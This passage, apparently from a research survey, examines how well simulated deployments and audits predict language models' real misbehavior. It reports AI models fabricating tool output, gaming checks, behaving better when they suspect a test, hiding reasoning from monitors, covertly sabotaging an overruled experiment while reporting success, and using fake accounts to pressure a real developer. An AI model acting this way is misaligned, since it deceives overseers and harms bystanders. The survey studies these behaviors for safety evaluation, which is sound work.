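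Neither model followed commands well enough for a safety test. Even Epona got the maneuver wrong in almost half of its rollouts, and both models were poor at starting and stopping. If driving software braked for a pedestrian and the generated car kept moving, the test would wrongly count a collision against the software. Epona's average error also passes the 1.8-meter limit, half the width of a typical American lane, after 3.2 seconds. A car at 50 kilometers per hour travels about 44 meters in that time, so a test of a whole trip through a busy junction would often last longer than that.

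*Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* reports that robot world models struggle to learn how actions cause outcomes, even when their training data includes extra failures. It attributes this to designs that treat actions as background information. *GigaWorld-1*, which drew on more than 324,000 rollouts of seven world models, also found that how a model represents actions affects how reliably it evaluates policies.

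On real clips, the network that scored the driving videos gave estimates of the car's path that were off by an average of 0.77 meters, so differences of that size between the models would mean little. The researchers checked their method by reproducing Vista's published score for following maneuvers, 30.7%, on videos that an earlier project had released. They had to generate Epona's videos themselves and convert the commands into a form it accepts, so the tests of the two models differed slightly. Vista and Epona also differ in design, training data and size. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often better-looking video comes with worse control, or why.

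Oefinger and colleagues tested only part of L2 and none of the levels above it. They compared the generated paths with the commands, not with a real car's movements, so the 3.2-second limit applies to how long Epona follows instructions, not how long it predicts the road correctly. They also did not test whether either model could detect and refuse unfamiliar conditions. Testing L3 and L4 would have required records of real failures and real drives, which more computing power cannot supply. The comparison included no driving policy, so it provides no direct evidence about whether either model would predict a real crash.

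## Do simulated deployments predict how language models behave after release?

The driving researchers had no records of real failures to compare with their simulations. A company with a popular chatbot has many, because its users hold a huge number of conversations and some go wrong. Within weeks of releasing a new model, the company can check whether its forecasts were right.

Most safety tests of language models don't produce forecasts that anyone could check this way. For example, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents in 1,072 scenarios, most of them written by a language model, with simulated tools that responded to the agents' commands. Each scenario pressured the agent to do something unsafe, such as closing a building permit while a fire inspection was still pending. Across 12 models, an average of 47.1% of runs were unsafe. Because the scenarios were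 designed to cause failures, this rate doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI estimated that rate. They gave a new model the openings of real conversations, forecast how often it would misbehave after release, and later compared the forecasts with the model's behavior in real use.

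### From old conversations to a checked forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix a set of grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior. Another language model applies them, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast.
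5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

Very little of this is simulated. The system under test is the real model, and the messages it answers were written by real people, not by a language model playing the user. The simulation stops after one reply, which gives errors little chance to build up but means it can't show how users would react to the new model. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The method's success with chat is therefore evidence for replaying recorded situations, not for learned simulators of people. The method uses a learned simulator only when a language model has to simulate the tools an agent uses.

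Williams and colleagues studied four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved content or advice that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

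They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used "challenging prompts", a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### What the forecasts got right

A developer releasing a new model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. To predict this, the researchers compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that an error affecting both equally would cancel out. They could compare this method with challenging prompts for nine kinds of forbidden content across three model changes, a total of 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

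That difference comes from only five cases, and three of them concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed on the challenging prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without the extremism cases, simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and challenging prompts in 7. Developers also can't tell before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 and challenging prompts in 16.

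The forecasts also came fairly close to the real rates. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error is a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and real rates on a logarithmic scale, based on 60 pairs (20 kinds of misbehavior for each of three models).

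As with easy and hard robot tasks, this correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty in about 247 of every 100,000 replies but produced extremist content in fewer than 5. Across GPT-5.4's 20 published rates, the simulated and real values have a correlation of about 0.88 on a log scale. The previous model's rates, without any simulation, have a correlation of about 0.87 with GPT-5.4's real rates.

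### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would forecast misbehavior better than assuming that nothing changes, but for GPT-5.4 it did not. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases they later observed. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to simulation would occur about 66% of the time (*p* = 0.66).

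A few of the forecasts show how uneven the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, and OpenAI could have used it to anticipate a threefold increase that the old rate could not reveal. The forecast for fabricated facts was much worse than the old rate. These two results largely decided the overall comparison, because the scoring gives more weight to common misbehavior. Simulation had the worse average score, but it would have had the better one if fabricated facts were excluded, and it would have lost by about two and a half times as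 much if lying about tools were excluded.

Simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But choosing those cases favors simulation, because the old rate is off by at least that factor in all of them. The other nine cases favor the old rate in the same way, and simulation was more accurate in only three of them.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Simulation underestimated its rate 21-fold, but had done better at the easier task of discovering the behavior. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later audited a simulation of that release, they found that the audit would have revealed the behavior in advance. This is only one behavior, and a fairly common one, so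 it is limited evidence that an audit would find others.

All the "real" rates are based on what the grader flagged. If the grader missed half of a model's lies both before and after release, the forecast could match the later rate exactly while both were half the true rate. To detect dishonesty, the grader relies on written reasoning that shows what the model knew or intended, so both rates could be too low if the model stopped writing this down.

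### Blind forecasts, but not all made before release

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The team therefore made its main forecasts without having seen the outcomes, but it had not finalized the method when the model came out.

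After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes in the simpler methods' figures. One had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a worse forecast than it was. The *p*-values changed considerably from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Simulation against the old rate | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
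| Improved simulation, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they made before release did not clearly beat either alternative.

### Unfaithful surroundings or changed conversations

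A forecast can be wrong because the simulated surroundings differ from the real service. It can also be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the openings contain replies that the old model wrote. To separate these sources of error, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations, once these existed. Any difference between that replay and real use comes from the surroundings. Any difference between that replay and the original forecast comes from the conversations. The two errors multiply:

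forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ replay) × (replay ÷ real rate)

For example, suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, the replay gives 20, and the forecast from older conversations is 30. The surroundings halve the rate and the older conversations then raise it by half, so the forecast is closer to the real rate than the replay is.

Williams and colleagues found that differences between the simulated and real surroundings caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the simulation had reproduced the surroundings perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

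This is encouraging because a developer can measure errors in the surroundings before release by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later model, reports median errors for this test of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behavior. Several errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance.

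A simulated deployment cannot measure changes in conversations that have not happened yet. The error from this source was small for the GPT-5 models, which succeeded one another within months and did similar jobs, but it may be larger for a model that people use in new ways. Misbehavior rates also vary while a single model is in use. For a typical kind of misbehavior, this variation was greater than the change from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods. The researchers therefore suggest using the most recent conversations.

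A developer also needs to keep the method stable long enough to check it. OpenAI changed its simulation so much between the next two releases that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened.

### A language model that plays the tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files, runs programs and contacts other services. The files will have changed by the time of the test, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools.

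They tested this simulator on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could draw on several records:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical response
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could actually run many commands
- a database of responses to similar commands in other sessions
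- network services that it could read but not change

This simulator was only partly learned, because when it ran a command on the copied code, the result came from the program rather than the language model's prediction.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another language model, the discriminator, a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The discriminator chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it used all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

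### What indistinguishable runs show

A discriminator can be almost unable to tell simulated runs from real ones even if their rates of serious misbehavior are very different, because most runs contain none. Suppose real agents do something harmful in 35 of every 100,000 runs, simulated agents never do, and everything else is identical. If a discriminator were shown pairs of one real and one simulated run, and recognized every harmful run as real, it would still have to guess on all the other pairs. It would mistake the simulated run for the real one about 49.98% of the time, compared with 50% if it guessed on every pair.

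More generally, if the best possible discriminator picks the real run with probability *A*, the rate of any behavior can differ between real and simulated runs by up to:

2*A* − 1

Here the discriminator picked the real run 50.5% of the time. Even if no discriminator could do better, the simulated and real rates of a behavior could differ by one percentage point, or 1,000 in 100,000. That is 100 times the simulated rate of misbehavior at the second-highest level of severity in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which is 0.01%, or 10 in 100,000.

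GPT-5.4 produced the real runs and GPT-5.5 produced the simulated ones. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 more misaligned in most categories. The discriminator's near-chance score did not reflect this difference, which the researchers wanted to measure.

Comparing simulated and real rates of misbehavior directly is better evidence. OpenAI says that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. But this was the easiest case for the simulator, because an agent repeating its own session is likely to issue many of the same commands, and the simulator can copy the recorded responses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session is less useful when a new model acts very differently. They give forecasts for GPT-5.5, but not the real rates needed to check them.

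The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, provides some evidence. The simulation indicated that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports increases of similar size in employees' real use. However, some of the openings came from sessions with an early version of Sol, so the forecast was not based only on GPT-5.5's conversations. The simulation was useful for comparing the two models even though it looked less realistic than the earlier one, with a discriminator picking the simulated run as the real one only 42% of the time.

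OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar comparison on more than 54,000 Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior.

### What simulated tools get wrong

A simulated tool can give a convincing response while getting the command's effects wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as simulators on 400 commands from 167 small software systems, such as a login service and an equipment-rental database. Each model received the system's current state, the command and the code that would carry it out, and had to predict the message the agent would see and every change to the stored data. The researchers ran the real code to get the correct answers.

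The models got the data right at least 99% of the time when a command should have changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it should have changed something. Accuracy fell from 36–72% for commands that made one change to at most 4% for those that made five.

One command checked a login code and had to update five values. Six of the seven models predicted the correct message, but none got all five values right. For four of the models, 50 to 64% of the wrong predictions about commands with three or more changes still included exactly the right message. An agent would see nothing unusual until it needed the missing data. In another case, an agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and four models rejected them for made-up reasons. One rejected them as duplicates recorded within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart.

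These scores somewhat understate how good simulated tools are. The researchers required an exact match, and about a quarter of the failures on commands with three or more changes involved a value such as the time of execution, which no model could have predicted. An agent might never detect that a timestamp is a few seconds off. Some of the groups were also very small. In a larger test with 100 commands for each number of changes, accuracy was 53 to 81% for one change and 1 to 6% for five, but rose to as much as 24% for seven. Many of the easier commands with several changes repeated a single pattern, such as blocking ten dates in a row on a calendar. Letting the models reason before answering helped little, and accuracy on commands that changed something was still between 19 and 25%.

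OpenAI's simulator avoids many of these errors when it runs commands on a real copy of the code. The errors matter more for services outside that copy, such as a cloud database. Liu and colleagues also gave the models the correct state before every command. A simulator that has to remember its own earlier responses can build on its mistakes.

Such errors could bias a forecast in either direction. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. A simulator that invents a refusal might therefore cause an agent to bypass a restriction, while one that omits the faults of real services would make the agent look safer than it is. Comparing two agents cancels this bias only if both react to the errors in the same way.

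### Misbehavior too rare to appear

Even with perfect surroundings, a simulation can miss something rare. If a behavior occurs with probability *p* in each reply, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent replies is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on *p*, at 95% confidence, of about:

3 ÷ *n*

If a simulation of 100,000 replies contains no cases, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that writes 100 million replies a day would produce about 3,000 cases daily.

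The limit also holds only if the grader detects every case. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000. Unfamiliar misbehavior may be harder to detect. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on 21 real sessions that people had judged serious, and the monitor rated them serious 97.6% of the time. When the researchers removed each serious case's category from the monitor's instructions, it still flagged 95% of the cases at some level of concern but rated fewer than half as serious. Human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious.

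Williams and colleagues allowed for this difficulty when they looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. The audit found none, so they could rule out, at 95% confidence, any new kind with a rate above about 2.9 in 100,000. They needed seven times as many replies as in the earlier example to reach about the same limit, because their audit might miss something that appeared only once or twice.

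OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happened once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The researchers suggest oversampling riskier conversations and then correcting the estimates to account for this. That would help only if old conversations can trigger the failure. If the failure depends on an ability that the previous model lacked, users may never have asked for anything that would reveal it.

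### Forecasts from public conversations

People outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues had three newer models each write new final replies to 100,000 of these chats.

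Predictions based on WildChat, a public set of conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. WildChat predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance. An outside auditor could use such results to decide which problems to investigate first, but would often be wrong about which model is safer.

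Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could have been due to chance. No one has tested whether WildChat conversations can predict the behavior of other companies' models, and they may work best for OpenAI's because they came from ChatGPT. Auditors of coding agents would need a different collection that records the files and tools the agents used.

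## What if the AI system can tell that its surroundings are simulated?

Forecasts like those by Williams and colleagues assume that a model answers a replayed conversation as it would answer a real one. Climate scientists don't need a similar assumption, because the atmosphere behaves the same whether or not anyone is modeling it. But a language model can react to signs that its surroundings are artificial, as the digital organisms in Avida did when they performed worse in the test environment. Evaluation awareness means that an AI system recognizes or suspects that it is being tested.

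Psychologists have long had a similar problem with people. Volunteers who guess what an experiment is about may try to confirm the hypothesis, or to look kinder than they are. In the early 1960s, Martin Orne drew attention to the cues that let them guess, which he called demand characteristics. Experimenters use cover stories to hide the aim, and ask volunteers afterward what they thought the study was for.

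AI developers do much the same when they make a test look like ordinary use, or ask a model whether it can tell the difference. But volunteers usually know they are in an experiment, even if they can only guess at its aim, whereas a model may have to guess whether it is in one. Developers have an advantage over psychologists because they can rerun the same model from the same starting point with one sentence changed.

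### Why good behavior becomes weak evidence

Recall the simulator that gives a clean result to 20% of the systems that would really fail and 80% of those that would not. If 10% of systems would fail, a clean result lowers the probability of failure to about 2.7%. Now suppose that the failing systems recognize the test 90% of the time, and that whenever they do, they behave just as a good system would. The share of failing systems that get a clean result becomes:

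0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is now 74/80, or about 0.93, so a clean result lowers the probability of failure only from 10% to about 9.3%. If the failing systems always recognized the test, the ratio would be 1 and a clean result would be no evidence.

More tests of the same kind may not help. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems would fail in real use, and 20 of those 100 recognize every test as a simulation and pass it. Even if repeated testing catches the other 80 and never flags a good system, 20 of the remaining 920 systems, about 2.2%, would still fail in real use. Further tests can't lower that figure if they contain the same signs of being simulated.

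A test can mislead when a model can tell it apart from a real situation and also behaves differently in it. The model need not be plotting anything; it may have learned in training to be more careful when a question looks like an exam. If a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, or suspects one just as often in comparable real situations, its behavior in the test can still be a good guide.

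### How often models recognize a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a finished transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process. The traditional tests included math and programming problems as well as tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating.

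| | Traditional tests | Real use | Simulated deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | at most 14% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% | at most 0.05% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% | at most 0.31% |

The last column follows from their finding that all three simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The classifier relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its false alarms in real use came from users informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

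Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it thinks are real and never in those it thinks are tests. If it could tell real situations from tests as well as the classifier can, it would misbehave in at most 0.11% of traditional tests but about 9.5% of real conversations. In a simulated deployment, it would misbehave at least 8.6% of the time, so a forecast based on the simulation would be nearly right.

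This example exaggerates the danger for GPT-5.2, which could identify tests when asked but mentioned them much less often on its own. The example may also make simulated deployment look better than it is, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model might notice that another model had written the previous replies.

Newer models seem to suspect more often that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). But a model can consider this possibility without believing it,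 and a cautious model might also consider it in real use. Without knowing how often Mythos 5.2 does so in real use, we can't tell from the 96% how well it distinguishes real use from tests.

The same report mentions that OpenAI's agents write down noticeably less of their reasoning when they learn that a monitor is watching. That could affect measurements of suspicion, because researchers mostly detect it by reading what a model writes.

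### Whether awareness changes behavior

The simplest way to find out is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this by adding only one line to a honeypot, a task that makes cheating easy and tempting: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

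Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost none of the honeypots in a larger benchmark, but it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task. A developer who used only the honeypots might have concluded that the model was almost perfectly honest. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison with the added line used a single environment. An outright statement is also a much stronger signal than the clues a model would normally have.

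Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. The company used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then decided whether awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The judge found that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the older Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Readers can't tell from the 43% alone whether to expect more or less misbehavior in real use.

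Without such an estimate, people who agree on a test result can still disagree about what it means. After Claude Mythos 5 behaved badly in an AISI test, newer models did better in similar tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

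### Petri

Many of these audits use Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents the surroundings of another. The first model, called the auditor, is given a short description of a scenario, such as a coding assistant that learns that it will be replaced. The auditor writes the assistant's instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the assistant tries to use. It can also go back to an earlier point and try a different message. A third model then reads the transcript and scores the assistant's behavior. The assistant is the real system under test, while a learned simulator produces almost everything around it.

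Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clues that can reveal such an audit to the model. Environment-driven clues are mistakes in the simulation, such as a tool that returns contradictory results. Task-driven clues come from the scenario itself, such as a model having unusual authority and an easy chance to abuse it. Researchers can fix mistakes in the simulation, but removing task-driven clues may also remove the temptation they want to study.

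Anthropic's researchers added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and they revised the scenarios by hand. Together these changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, although several acted on their own initiative less. Based on the transcripts, the researchers thought this was likely because some models missed the opportunities for misbehavior, which had been surrounded with mundane material to make the scenarios more realistic.

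Anthropic has since found that reducing awareness of being tested increases misbehavior in some newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8, as one would expect if those models behave better when they suspect a test. In some models from other developers, however, lower awareness has gone with less misbehavior.

Both patterns appeared when researchers had the audited model criticize the auditor's messages so that the auditor could make them more realistic. The models then mentioned tests about half as often. Scores for concerning behavior rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and fell slightly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers think the more gradual, detailed audits made the Claude models more likely to give in to user pressure, while the scenarios for GPT-5.5 became less harmful.

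If they are right, some of the change came from the new scenarios rather than from the models' beliefs about them. An experiment that adds or removes a single sentence avoids most of this problem. Because the results are mixed, a developer also can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a standard margin to every misbehavior rate, since some models' rates might need to be lowered instead.

### The realism win rate

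A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so researchers also measure how easy an audit is to recognize. A language model judge compares an audit transcript with one from real use, as in OpenAI's check on its simulated tools. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge rates the audit as more realistic.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) used this measure to test a way of improving Petri. The researchers gave the auditor a library of real instructions, tool descriptions and code for its scenarios. In each of five scenarios, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make a program pass a test and told it not to change the test. The model could make the program pass only by cheating. The researchers ran ten audits per scenario and compared each transcript with 25 of the first author's sessions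 with Claude Code, a coding agent.

The real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, though the margins of error were large.

The result for Sonnet 4.5 has two possible explanations. The model may cheat about as often whether or not it suspects a test, in which case even the crude audits showed fairly accurately how it handles impossible coding tasks. Or the improved audits may still have been easy to recognize, so that the researchers were comparing one obvious test with another. Kissane and colleagues allow for the second explanation, since a model might change its behavior only when it is at least 99% confident about whether it is being tested.

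The experiment was also too small to detect a modest change. With 50 independent audits in each condition and a cheating rate near one half, a change would have to be about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant.

A win rate of 32.8% may not mean the audits were fairly realistic, because the score depends partly on which model is the judge and the order in which it sees the transcripts. In audits about resisting shutdown and evading oversight, Sonnet 4.5 chose the audit 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the audit came second. For Opus 4.5, a stronger judge, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Even with the order balanced, Sonnet 4.5 gave these audits win rates of 28 to 45%, although it had rated every one of them less realistic than every real transcript when it scored them one at a time. Opus 4.5 gave the same audits only 4 to 7%. In a small trial with audits that used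 real materials, Opus 4.5 never picked the audit in 50 comparisons, even when it came second.

This makes it more likely that a capable model could have recognized the improved audits, as the second reading requires, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would have cheated more if fooled. According to peralice, Fable 5.2 seems to be the first model whose cheating depends on whether someone tells it about the test. That fits the first reading for older models such as Sonnet 4.5, but assuming the same of newer models would be risky.

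Making individual messages more realistic has not helped much with whole conversations. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a tool that imitates the way real people write to chatbots. It raised the win rate of an audit's first message from 23% to 47%, but did not improve the win rate of whole conversations. The judge's explanations cited unnatural users less often, in 7% of cases instead of 21%, but still often cited a story that was too neat or a harmful situation typical of tests.

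The second complaint is hard to fix because real conversations can provoke it too. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to rate real but harmful conversations as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, adding real materials alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and doing both raised it only to 19.3%.

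A low win rate can therefore mean that an audit is badly made, or just that its subject is unusual. The fairest comparison would be with transcripts of real situations that are equally dangerous, but developers have few of these. If a model is as suspicious in those situations as in the audit, its behavior in the audit may carry over to them, even if the audit looks artificial next to an ordinary coding session.

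### Showing that a behavior is possible

A Petri audit can still show that a model is capable of a behavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project. Gemini objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to describe itself, and the project's leader overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced a file that the experiment needed with one full of zeros. The run finished normally but changed almost nothing, and Gemini reported success. It admitted this only when the leader asked directly what it had done.

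Gemini did something like this covertly in 11 of 20 runs, so the first case was not a fluke. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 34 to 74%, but it covers only repeated runs of this one scenario. The rate in real use also depends, as with the hospital robots, on how often such situations arise, which Petri doesn't estimate. If they arose once in 1,000 sessions and Gemini misbehaved in 55% of them, it would misbehave in 55 of every 100,000 sessions. If they arose once in a million sessions, the overall rate would be a thousand times lower. Lynch and colleagues had also searched for scenarios that would produce striking failures, and refined this one against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that another model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would affect it.

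Evaluation awareness also makes the 55% uncertain. Gemini wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspicion made sabotage more likely. The 4 sabotaged runs without stated suspicion are better evidence that the model might do this in real use, although it may have had suspicions it did not write down.

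An incident at AISI in July 2026 is a strong argument against dismissing the other seven on the grounds that a model that thinks nothing is real has no reason to hold back. During a test of its hacking abilities, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat misbehavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

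## How can a few real observations correct a large simulation?

A developer who can't make a simulator perfectly realistic can sometimes measure how wrong it is. If she observes the real outcomes of some cases she has also simulated, she can use the differences to correct the rest of her simulated results. Social scientists have studied closely when this works, because many of them want to use language models in place of human subjects. Questioning a model costs little, takes almost no time and avoids the fatigue that long questionnaires cause in people.

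Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish three strategies for using simulated answers in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Some researchers check that a model reproduces known human results, then rely on its answers to related questions that they haven't put to people. Others use the model only to choose which studies to run with people. In the third strategy, statistical correction, which Hullman and colleagues call calibration, researchers collect both human and simulated answers for a small sample and use the differences to remove the bias from a much larger set of simulated answers.

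### How closely simulated people match real ones

Two large comparisons provide much of the evidence for validating first. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments, in which researchers had shown different material to different groups of Americans and compared their answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer as representative samples of Americans would. Its predictions of the effects had a 0.85 correlation with the real ones and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

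The final version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 469 effects and 119,330 people. The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the measured effects remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online when its training data ended. The correlation was lower for a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once, but experts predicted those results about as well as GPT-4 did. GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist who reviewed the study.

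In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used AI models to simulate experiments from five psychology and management journals, in which people read about a situation and reported how they would respond. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation between simulated and human effects at about 0.5 in the paper's final version, which covers 156 experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of main effects, the effects of a single factor such as a politer message. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

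The first version of that study gives both rates for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the significant main effects, in the same direction as in people, and produced significant effects in 71.6% of cases where people had shown none. A significant simulated effect therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 76/71.6, or 1.06. If half the effects a psychologist studies are real, a significant result from GPT-4 would raise the probability that an effect is real from 50% to about 51%. This calculation may understate how informative GPT-4 was, because some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Still, the 76% alone makes GPT-4 look much more informative than it was.

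One reason for the extra significant results may be that simulated answers tend to vary less than human ones. This can exaggerate the standardized effect even when the simulation gets the difference between the averages exactly right. Suppose a new message raises the average answer by 2 points on a 100-point scale, both among people and in the simulation. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, the effect is 0.4 standard deviations, and a sample a quarter as large can detect it.

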